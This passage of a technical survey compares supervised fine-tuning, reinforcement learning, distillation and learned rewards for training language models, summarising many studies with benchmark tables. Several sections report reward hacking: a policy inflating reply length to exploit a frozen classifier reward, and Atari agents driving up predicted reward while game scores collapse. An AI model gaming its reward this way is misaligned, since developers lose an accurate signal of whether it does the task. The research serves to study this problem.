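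Whether SFT caught up depended heavily on who wrote the solutions. The table gives average scores on the general reasoning tests, where the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 33.8 and the RL-trained version 43.8.

| Amount of SFT data | Solutions from the RL-trained model | Solutions from Qwen3-14B | Best mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem, about 15,000 | 38.7 | 34.9 | 40.1 (70% from the RL-trained model) |
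| As many attempts as RL, about 138,000 | 43.7 | 36.7 | 44.4 (90% from the RL-trained model) |

Qwen3-14B is a larger and stronger model, but its solutions were much less useful. Training on nine times as many of them raised the score by less than two points. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' account, because the RL-trained model started from Qwen2.5-7B and its solutions are therefore closer to what Qwen2.5-7B would have written.

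The best mixture scored only 0.6 points higher than RL, which is about the size of the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. Hou and colleagues also did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so the result is best read as a tie. They found another tie with Qwen3-8B-Base, where RL scored 42.5 and the best mixture, with half its data from each source, scored 42.6.

The averages also exaggerate how much reasoning ability SFT failed to transfer in the experiments with one solution per problem. About three quarters of RL's lead came from two of the twelve tests, MMLU-Pro and a variant of it. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10 percent. The original model scored 9.2, the RL-trained model scored 45.7, and the model trained with SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1. A score this far below chance suggests that the grader often could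 not find an answer in the form it expected. On the other ten tests, the averages are 44.7 for RL, 43.2 for SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions and 41.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's, compared with 37.5 for the original model. As in the card game, much of what looked like poor generalization may have been failure to follow the test's instructions.

### Rare solution methods

Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to better coverage of rare solution methods. They had a language model label the methods in each solution, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction, and found 138 methods, a few very common and many rare. A dataset with one solution per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods, and one with eight solutions per problem covered 132. The attempts generated during RL covered 137. Part of this increase comes from dataset size alone, because they counted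 a method as covered only if it appeared at least 100 times.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether rare methods in the training data change what a model does. They trained one model only on solutions that used common methods and compared it with a model trained on the full range. On MMLU-Pro, the restricted model used rare methods in 455 answers and got 40 right, while the other model used them in 550 and got 108 right. Training on rare methods made the model somewhat more likely to try them and about twice as likely to succeed when it did. These counts don't show how much of the overall improvement came from rare methods.

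More computation does not explain the improvement. When Hou and colleagues trained on the 39,623 correct solutions three times over, which takes nearly as much computation as one pass through all the attempts, the model did worse than with the full dataset. It also didn't matter much that most of the added attempts ended in a wrong answer. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong attempts with new correct ones changed the average from 43.7 to 43.4. One language model judged the intermediate steps entirely or mostly correct in 82 percent of a sample of wrong attempts, and another did so in 91 percent.

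They also prove a version of the argument for a one-layer transformer. Each problem has K correct answers, one for each method. RL learns all K methods equally well. SFT learns a method reliably if the method makes up at least 1/log K of the training data. If the share is at most 1/K, SFT gives the right answer at most half the time on new problems that require that method. The proof starts from a model that is equally likely to use each method. A real pretrained model is already more likely to use some methods than others, and by Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem RL would tend to preserve those differences, so RL probably covers rare methods less evenly in practice.

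### What the RL-trained model contributed

SFT matched RL only when at least half of its data came from the RL-trained model, so much of the exploration still came from RL. Testing whether SFT can match RL without this help requires taking the solutions from the original model.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection sampling by training Qwen3-4B-Base on synthetic counting problems. In a typical problem, the model must filter and transform a range of integers, then give a count or a sum. Both methods used the same 100 problems, the same programmed answer checker as the reward, and 19,200 sampled answers each. Rejection sampling drew all its answers from the original model at the start and trained on the correct ones. It also received far more tuning than GRPO, with 27 trial runs.

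| Training problems | Original model | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 67.3 | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| Mixed difficulty | 67.3 | 69.6 | 78.8 |

Rejection sampling barely changed the original model's accuracy, while GRPO raised it by 7 to 12 points. Using the same number of attempts was therefore not enough to match GRPO when they all came from the original model. Chaudhry also tried three rounds of rejection sampling, each drawing answers from the latest version of the model. On a selected set of 73 problems, these rounds closed about 30 percent of the gap to GRPO. GRPO drew new answers 300 times and also learned from the wrong ones, so either difference could explain the remaining gap.

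RL achieved this by making the model reliably produce, on the first try, solutions it could already find. Given 64 tries, the original model solved 98 percent of a sample of 100 test problems, so RL did not have to discover new kinds of solution.

RL may also do better because it selects useful problems automatically. If a model's answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO, so GRPO effectively trains it on problems of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap. In Chaudhry's experiment, the original model solved 73 of the 100 problems in some but not all of eight attempts. Restricting rejection sampling to these 73 did not help, as it scored 66.9 percent, compared with 69.6 percent with all 100. The experiment covers one artificial task and three training runs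 per method, and the tests on longer problems were inconclusive because the GRPO-trained models' answers often ran past the length limit.

### Cloning and reward learning from the same demonstrations

All of these studies used programmed rewards. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, compared SFT with a learned reward inferred from the same demonstrations. Their method, PARED, resembles GAIL, but its discriminator is a simple classifier that sees only eight named features of each reply. Two are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness by another language model, one is length, and the rest describe the mix of topics. The reward is

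r = log P(reply is a demonstration | its features)

As in GAIL, the classifier keeps learning from the policy's latest replies during RL, which here includes a KL penalty.

The task was to answer questions in a way that suits either adults or children, with a separate reward for each audience. GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results. The table shows the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, in which each model's reply beat the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's. The margins of error are about 3 to 4 points.

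| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.9 | 79.0 |
| Learned reward alone | 64.6 | 72.1 |
| SFT, then learned reward | 65.5 | 85.8 |

The learned reward did better than SFT with few demonstrations but worse with many. A plausible reason is that the classifier has only 45 numbers to fit for each audience, so a few hundred demonstrations are enough to fit them fairly well. But the reward uses only eight features, which limits what the classifier can learn from thousands more, while SFT can keep learning details of wording and content. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so these scores measure how much each method learns from its demonstrations, not how well it would handle a change like the new rules in the card game.

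The reward also uses ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, which SFT did not have. Wiliński and colleagues tested RL on the plain average of the two ratings, without the demonstrations. Starting from the original model, it won 72.4 percent of the time, about the same as PARED's 72.1, so the demonstrations may have added little to the ratings in that setting. After SFT on 4,000 demonstrations, however, RL on the plain ratings lowered the score from 79.0 to 73.8, while PARED raised it to 85.8. The classifier's learned weighting of the features clearly helped there. DPO, with the demonstrations as the preferred replies, reached 82.0 from the same SFT model.

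Because the features have names, Wiliński and colleagues could see how a policy exploits the reward. The first classifier they fitted gave higher scores to longer replies. They froze it and used it as the reward to train the SFT model. The average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the policy's reply scored higher than a demonstration in about 92 percent of pairs under the frozen reward, but its win rate against the original model had fallen far below its level before RL, to 58.1 percent. When the classifier kept learning from new replies, it stopped rewarding extra length. Replies stayed at around 648 tokens, and the win rate was 85.8 percent.

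SFT's lead over the learned reward with 4,000 demonstrations depended on one badly chosen feature, length. When length was removed, the learned reward alone won 84.6 percent of the time, compared with 79.0 percent for SFT, and running SFT first made no difference. Even a frozen reward reached 83.2 percent.

The ranking also changed with other models and data. Wiliński and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 4,000 demonstrations written by DeepSeek-V3.2 for UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts. SFT won 56.1 percent of comparisons, the learned reward alone 71.7 percent, and the two in sequence 66.6 percent. With Gemma 3 and the original demonstrations, the figures were 50.1, 51.7 and 61.8 percent, in the same order. All these experiments used 4,000 demonstrations, so the number of demonstrations is not enough to predict whether SFT or a learned reward does better.

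## How hard success is to find by trial

Practice can teach a policy what demonstrations leave out, but RL learns from differences in reward, and a policy that never succeeds may get the same reward every time. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and the reward is 1 if all 20 are right and 0 otherwise. A policy that chooses at random succeeds with probability 0.5²⁰, or about once in a million attempts. A clone that gets each choice right 90 percent of the time succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or about once in eight. The clone therefore succeeds more than 100,000 times as often, although it is less than twice as accurate on each choice.

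Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out what this means for GRPO, which gives attempt i in a group the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, with a tiny constant added to σ to avoid dividing by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt fails, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, which is why GRPO learns nothing from such a problem. With groups of eight, about 65 percent of the clone's groups would contain a success, compared with one in 130,000 of the random policy's.

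Some versions of RL score a failure as −1 without comparing it to the group, so even a group of failures makes those answers less likely. In the example, however, ruling out one wrong sequence leaves more than a million others. Partial credit helps much more. If each right choice earned its own point, a random policy would earn about ten points per attempt and could start learning immediately.

The same problem arises even earlier when the reward is learned from comparisons. People judge the policy's own attempts, and if none of them makes any progress, the judgments contain little information about success for the reward model to learn from.

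### Preferences and demonstrations in nine Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested imitation, learned rewards and a combination of the two. They chose three of their nine games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) because points in them are hard to find by trial and error. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game.

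The imitation agent learned from these recordings without practice. The preference agent practiced for 50 million steps with a reward fitted to comparisons of 1.7-second clips, much as in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. The combined agent started with imitation, then practiced with a learned reward while continuing to train on the demonstrations. In one version, the reward model also received automatic labels that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early ones. Agents that used preferences had 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels. A program that knew the game score supplied these labels in most runs, and human contractors supplied them in the rest.

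The table gives average scores with 6,800 labels from the program. The combined agent also had the automatic labels. The last column shows the same algorithm trained on demonstrations and the game's own score.

| Game | Expert | Preferences alone | Demonstrations and preferences | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
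| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Q∗bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Hero | 71,023 | No gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |

Agents trained from preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In games like these, usually neither clip in a pair shows the agent scoring, so many of the labels are ties. Demonstrations led the agent to places where it could score. In Q∗bert, an agent with demonstrations and the fewest labels beat one with the most labels and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved performance significantly.

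In Enduro, a driving game, demonstrations hurt performance because the expert was weak. An agent trained on preferences alone scored far higher than the expert, while continued training on the demonstrations kept its score down. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out this imitation during practice, which helped in Enduro but lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still relied on the demonstrations.

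Imitation alone won in Private Eye. Adding preferences there seriously damaged the agent's performance unless the reward model also had the automatic labels.

The paper's abstract says that the combined method beat imitation in seven games, while the results section says it did so in all but Private Eye, which makes eight. According to the discussion, seven is the number of wins with only about 1,000 comparisons. The count of eight apparently allows for more feedback. In six games, the combined method beat imitation in every condition tested.

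This imitation agent was easy to beat because it had only a few episodes to learn from and no practice. In the games with scarce rewards, the combined agent still scored well below the expert, with less than a tenth of the expert's score in Montezuma's Revenge. The wins show that adding preferences and practice to demonstrations helps, but not that giving preferences is a better use of a person's time than giving demonstrations.

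Collecting some demonstrations typically halved the human time agents needed to reach a given level of performance. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, 6,800 labels take about nine hours. The demonstrations, at 15 frames a second, took between 12 and 84 minutes per game.

### When labelers try to guide the search

The contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere useful. This could in principle make exploration easier, but their labels produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behavior. Human labels did clearly worse than the program's in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not deduct points for this, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they rewarded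 hitting the ball more than scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

Agents also exploited reward models trained on the program's labels. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. As in Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment, new labels during training helped, and the exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. These three games are the ones chosen for hard exploration, so good initial demonstrations did not remove the need for continued feedback.

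### Distillation and direct RL on a smaller model

Language models begin RL with far more knowledge than an Atari agent, but a small model may still rarely solve a hard problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared two ways of teaching Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to reason. One version was trained with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. The other learned by SFT from 800,000 examples generated with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 model, and had no RL of its own. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved on the first try.

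| Test | Direct RL | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation beat direct RL by the most on the two tests where direct RL did worst, as we would expect if RL had trouble finding correct solutions to hard problems. But DeepSeek had trained the teacher with RL, so RL still did much of the exploration, as in Hou and colleagues' experiments.

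The strength of the starting model mattered too. DeepSeek's early RL runs on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. But after RL, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

A better RL recipe can also change the result. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5-32B on three easier mathematics tests. The version trained with DAPO, a later RL method, averaged 93.6 percent, while the distilled model averaged 91.4 percent and a version trained with another RL recipe averaged 85.1 percent. The lower-scoring recipe may have used problems that were too easy. Scores this close to 100 percent are weak evidence of how the models would compare on problems as hard as AIME's,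 where distillation's lead had been greatest.

### Whether RL finds solutions the starting model lacks

Distillation can pass on solutions that a student would not have found. Researchers disagree about whether RL can also take a model beyond what it could already do. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

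pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Raising its first-try accuracy to 50 percent would add at most 8 points to pass@256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RL-trained models solved more problems than their starting models when given few attempts at each, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, first-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The starting model could solve nearly all the problems that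 the RL model could. A distilled model, by contrast, beat its starting model at every number of attempts.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might get the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the starting model's rarest successes on GSM8K and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems. They found the same pattern in programming, where guesses are very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

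They concluded that RL makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, with some loss of range. ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged RL training, came to the more optimistic conclusion that long training can enable a model to solve problems it could not solve at the start, even with extensive sampling. *AuXSpec* (2026) cites ProRL as finding the largest gains where the starting model was weak.

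In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) studied the question using a model whose training data they knew completely. They trained a small transformer from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one step at a time. They then used RL to reward it for reducing a long string to the right single letter. On the harder problems, the step-by-step solution did not fit within the length limit, so the model needed valid shortcuts. For example, if "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step.

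Before RL, the model solved 17.5 percent of 80 test problems in 1,024 attempts, and none at the two hardest levels. After RL, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. Shortcuts of this kind became common only after about 5,000 rounds of training. Sixty percent of the training problems were easy enough to solve without shortcuts, so the model had rewards to learn from before it could solve the hard ones.

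Imitating the model's own successes improved results faster at first but then leveled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues trace the plateau to invalid steps that happened to appear in successful attempts. Imitation copies these steps along with the rest of the attempt, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning (RL) method, discourages steps that are more common in failures than in successes. The researchers found a similar advantage for RL when training Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits.

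RL also expanded the range of problems a model could solve in AuXSpec, a system that writes formal specifications for programs. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 85.7 percent of the test problems and the RL model solved 96.3 percent. The RL model solved 33 problems that the SFT model did not, and missed one that the SFT model solved.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the decline that Yue and colleagues observed. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already close to 100 percent. More training on the problem cannot raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model can lose rare solutions to other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, first-try accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose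 only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. The model became able to solve some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks.

Another proposed cause of narrowing is SFT before RL. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both first-try accuracy and pass@32, and suggests that narrowing occurs when SFT has already shown the model solutions to the same questions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also saw narrowing in mathematics when they ran RL on pretrained models without SFT.

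A little help from a teacher seems to make RL more dependable at widening the range of problems a model can solve. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@256 on three years of AIME problems from 57.8 to 60.0 percent, while a method that added teacher guidance raised it to 70.0 percent. Cai and colleagues used even less guidance. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems it had solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, then ran RL. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

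The newer results are hard to reconcile with the claim that RL only sharpens existing abilities. They suggest that RL can add new ones when the model can already solve some of the training problems and solving those helps it learn to solve harder ones. When the training problems don't allow this progression, a few demonstrations can supply the missing step.

### Demonstrations first, rewards second

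Many developers combine the methods, using SFT to make success common enough to find by trial and then RL to make it reliable. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* describes a growing preference for such combinations in applied work from 2023 to 2025.

How much RL needs demonstrations depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without SFT, solved 77.9 percent of AIME 2024, nearly as much as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8 percent. A large pretrained model could evidently find enough correct answers by itself. On ArenaHard, a test of general prompts, DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored only 53.6 percent, compared with 92.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1, though DeepSeek-R1's training differed in more than SFT.

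Researchers have also tried mixing demonstrations into RL, and several reported better results than from the standard sequence of SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this advantage to software bugs. To save memory, training programs often split a batch of examples into pieces and add up the resulting updates. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, kept only the first piece's update in some configurations. A smaller bug in another program gave the wrong weight to examples of different lengths. The bugs weakened the SFT baselines but mostly didn't affect the mixed methods, which ran on different software. Fixing both raised one SFT model's average score from 48.3 to 54.0.

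The table compares average scores on mathematics tests after the fixes. All methods used the same 46,000 problems with demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1. The two models' averages cover slightly different sets of tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 |
| Best of five mixed methods | 53.2 | 21.5 |

The large difference on Llama fits the 20-choice example. Llama had seen relatively little mathematical reasoning in pretraining. After SFT, it earned a reward on about 60 percent of attempts at the start of RL. With two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues ran themselves, it started near zero and never passed 30 percent in 500 steps.

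The comparison covers only mathematics and two fairly small models. One mixed method did better than SFT followed by RL on tests from other subjects, and a mixed method might also help if it started from a properly trained SFT model. Because the bugs affected general-purpose SFT software, researchers who found that RL beat SFT in other studies may have unknowingly used a weakened baseline.

### When SFT makes later RL worse

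Too much SFT can make later RL less effective. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics demonstrations for either 2 or 32 passes. The longer training barely changed first-try accuracy on MATH-500, which was 15.2 percent after 2 passes and 15.8 percent after 32, but it cut the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a measure of how varied they are, from 0.184 to 0.024. RL then improved the 32-pass model much less than the 2-pass model. A model that is nearly certain of every token tends to give the same answer each time, so its attempts at a problem are more often all right or all wrong, which leaves GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from.

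Stopping SFT early doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model with too little SFT may not be ready for RL either. Liu and colleagues instead repaired overtrained models by averaging their weights with the original model's and resetting the units most responsible for the overconfidence, after which RL worked better.

Accuracy after SFT is also a poor guide to accuracy after RL. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took models trained with different versions of SFT and gave them all the same RL on logic puzzles. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version that scored best before RL scored worst after it.

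They attribute this to demonstrations that the learner is unlikely to continue as the teacher did. Suppose a teacher takes a step and then continues in a way that has probability 0.72 for the teacher but only 0.02 for the learner. SFT teaches the learner to take the step, but during RL it will rarely complete the solution that made the step worthwhile. Their method, PEAR, multiplies the loss on each token by the learner's probability for the rest of the solution divided by the teacher's, here about 0.03, with limits to keep the weights stable. After RL, Qwen3-1.7B solved 38.3 percent of the puzzles with PEAR and 13.1 percent with ordinary SFT.

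The evidence still supports using demonstrations first when success is rare. But the goal of that stage is a model that succeeds sometimes and in varied ways, which may not be the model that copies the demonstrations best. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent SFT methods designed around this trade-off.

### Giving partial credit for long answers

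Developers can also make success easier to find by changing the reward. This matters most for long answers, which a model almost never reproduces exactly. If a model gives each token of a 200-token reference answer a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is about 7 in 10 billion, so a reward for matching it exactly would almost always be zero. A reward equal to the logarithm of that probability would be about −21, and it would rise noticeably if even a few tokens became more likely.

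*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) tested both kinds of reward. The model first wrote out its reasoning, and the likelihood-based rewards depended on how probable that reasoning made the reference answer. On mathematics problems with short answers, the log-probability reward matched or beat an ordinary correctness reward. On proofs and general instructions, rewards based on exact matches or plain probability failed to improve the model, while the log-probability reward improved it only as much as SFT did.

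The model achieved this by cutting its reasoning to almost nothing, which made the training very similar to SFT. Rewarding longer reasoning kept the reasoning from shrinking but hurt performance. Partial credit had solved the exploration problem, but the reward still measured only how well the model could predict one reference text. RARO, which beat SFT on poetry, avoids that limit because its critic judges the model's own answer.

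## Whether judging is easier than doing

A person can check a completed sudoku by looking for repeated digits in its 27 rows, columns and boxes, but completing one can take an hour. The generation–verification gap is the degree to which judging an output is easier than producing a good one. Much of the case for learned rewards rests on this gap, including the claim that a reward is a shorter description of a task than a policy. People can judge a backflip they could never perform, but which training method makes better use of their judgments depends on whether a neural network needs fewer examples to learn to judge than to learn to act.

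Swamy and colleagues use this idea to explain why RLHF tends to beat DPO. The result is puzzling because, by the data-processing inequality, RLHF's reward model can't add information to the comparisons it was fitted to and may lose some. DPO avoids that loss by training the policy on the comparisons directly. RL adds no new information about human preferences either, because the reward model scores the policy's new replies and no person judges them.

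Because both methods learn from human judgments, this comparison does not show whether judgments are more useful than demonstrations. It is relevant to imitation because the choice between fitting a policy to the data and fitting a reward also arises with demonstrations.

### Why both routes should give the same policy

The theorem that RLHF and direct fitting give the same policy assumes matching classes, meaning that the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions. The proof starts from the fact that any policy can serve as a reward model if it scores a reply by its log-probability:

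r(y) = log π(y | x)

Direct fitting finds the policy, π̂, whose scores best explain the human choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Reward-model fitting searches the same set of scores with the same objective, so it produces the reward log π̂. RL with a bonus for varied output then gives each reply a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The exponential of log π̂ is π̂, so RL returns the directly fitted policy. For example, if π̂ gives three possible replies probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, and RL turns these back into the original probabilities.

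A version of the theorem for DPO, which includes a reference policy, also assumes that the model can represent the policies that best fit the comparisons out of all possible policies.

Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for demonstrations. SPIN, a method from 2024, turns demonstrations into comparisons by treating each one as better than the model's own reply to the same prompt. It seems to gain from practice, as GAIL does. But with a linear loss, its expected update is exactly the same as that of SFT. One part of the update makes the demonstration more likely, and the other makes the model's own reply less likely. Averaged over the model's replies, the second part is zero. Suppose the model writes reply A 80 percent of the time and reply B 20 percent. Pushing A down lowers A's score relative to B's by an amount proportional to 0.2, and pushing B down raises it by an amount proportional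 to 0.8. The average change is

0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

This result holds without matching classes, but it depends on the linear loss. With a logistic loss, the size of each update varies from pair to pair, so the changes may not cancel. The theorem also does not cover methods such as GAIL and RARO, in which a critic learns to recognize the demonstrations.

### The same comparisons, used twice

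To test the equivalence, Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training using Pythia language models and human comparisons of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' study. Offline DPO trained on these comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model fitted to the same comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Both versions used the same settings and number of updates per pass. GPT-4o then compared each model's summaries of 600 posts with human-written ones. The table shows how often each model won, in percent, averaged over three training runs for the DPO models.

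| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | Not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Starting from the same SFT model, online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both model sizes. With the smaller model, a round of online training after offline DPO helped much more than a second pass through the human pairs, although the online round used no new human data. Online DPO also did better when Swamy and colleagues measured how well the policies fit the human choices, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They used this measure to check whether the gain came only from a style GPT-4o rates highly.

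The theorem assumes exact optimization, which clearly did not hold, because the second offline pass still improved the smaller model. Swamy and colleagues reply that optimization was equally imperfect on both sides, which is plausible but hard to verify when the training pairs are so different. The best and worst of 25 summaries may differ more clearly than two summaries that people happened to compare.

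### Five explanations that fall short

A policy might learn more from its own replies than from those of people or other models. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language-model reasoning, summarizes a 2024 study in which Tang and colleagues came to this conclusion. Online training kept its advantage across loss functions and model sizes, and policies trained offline were better at telling good replies from bad ones but worse at writing them. Swamy and colleagues object that this explanation lacks a mechanism, because the labels on the new replies come from a reward model fitted to the old data. In principle, one could compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling any replies. But this objection is about whether new replies add information, and a policy with limited training could still learn faster from its own replies. Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that on-policy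 data reduces forgetting suggests one way this could happen.

The reference policy may also explain the gap. The KL penalty is an average over replies the policy would write, so offline DPO can control it reliably only if the dataset covers all of those replies. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But in earlier studies, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap, and SimPO, which has no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks.

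Online training might also face an easier optimization problem. Extra examples can speed up a search even when they add no information, just as filling in more squares makes a sudoku easier although the original clues already determine the answer. If this were the cause, more prompts should help. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, but the win rate rose only from 56.1 to 56.6 percent for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 percent for the larger one. This is good evidence against a benefit from the number of pairs alone, but weaker evidence against a benefit from training on the policy's own replies, since the policy trained on its own replies in both conditions.

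Reward models might learn better than policies from varied data, which could explain the gap between offline and online training. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, so Swamy and colleagues tested this with a narrower dataset of pairs written only by the SFT model and labeled by GPT-4o. If varied data caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk on this dataset. Offline DPO won 56.8 percent of the time, and a round of online training on top of it still raised this to 65.2 percent.

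The remaining possibility is that reward models judge unfamiliar replies better than policies do. Swamy and colleagues used three kinds of reward to pick the best of up to 25 summaries: a separate reward model, a policy's log-probabilities, and the reward implied by DPO, which also involves the reference policy. The separate model gave the best picks, log-probabilities the next best, and DPO's reward the worst. But the order was the same on held-out human comparisons of the familiar kind, where the likelihood scores for the smaller model were 0.593, 0.567 and 0.526. Better judgment of unfamiliar replies cannot be the root cause if the difference already exists on familiar ones. The likelihood scores depend on the size of the differences between rewards as well as their order, so the test of picking summaries is more convincing.

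### A simple reward narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a good reward is often a simpler function than a good policy, and neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. In their maze example, a reward model only has to learn that reaching the goal without passing through a wall is better than anything else, while a policy has to learn which direction to take in every cell. A maze with 400 cells therefore requires 400 correct decisions from the policy.

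A language model has the same difficulty with each token it writes. A reward model can wait for the finished summary. To choose the first token well, a policy has to take into account the rewards of all the summaries that could begin with it. For the best policy under a reward r with a bonus for varied output, the score of a token a after the text s is

Q(s, a) = log Σ exp( r(y) )

where the sum runs over every complete reply y that begins with s followed by a. Computing the reward of one finished reply may be easy even when this sum is not. Rewards and policies may correspond one to one, but going from a reward to its best policy requires solving an RL problem.

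RLHF can take advantage of this by learning a simple reward first. RL then looks for a policy that is optimal for that reward, so RLHF considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons about as well but are not optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that if RL finds the exact optimum, RLHF gives the same result as direct fitting restricted to the smaller set that RLHF searches. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction on DPO directly.

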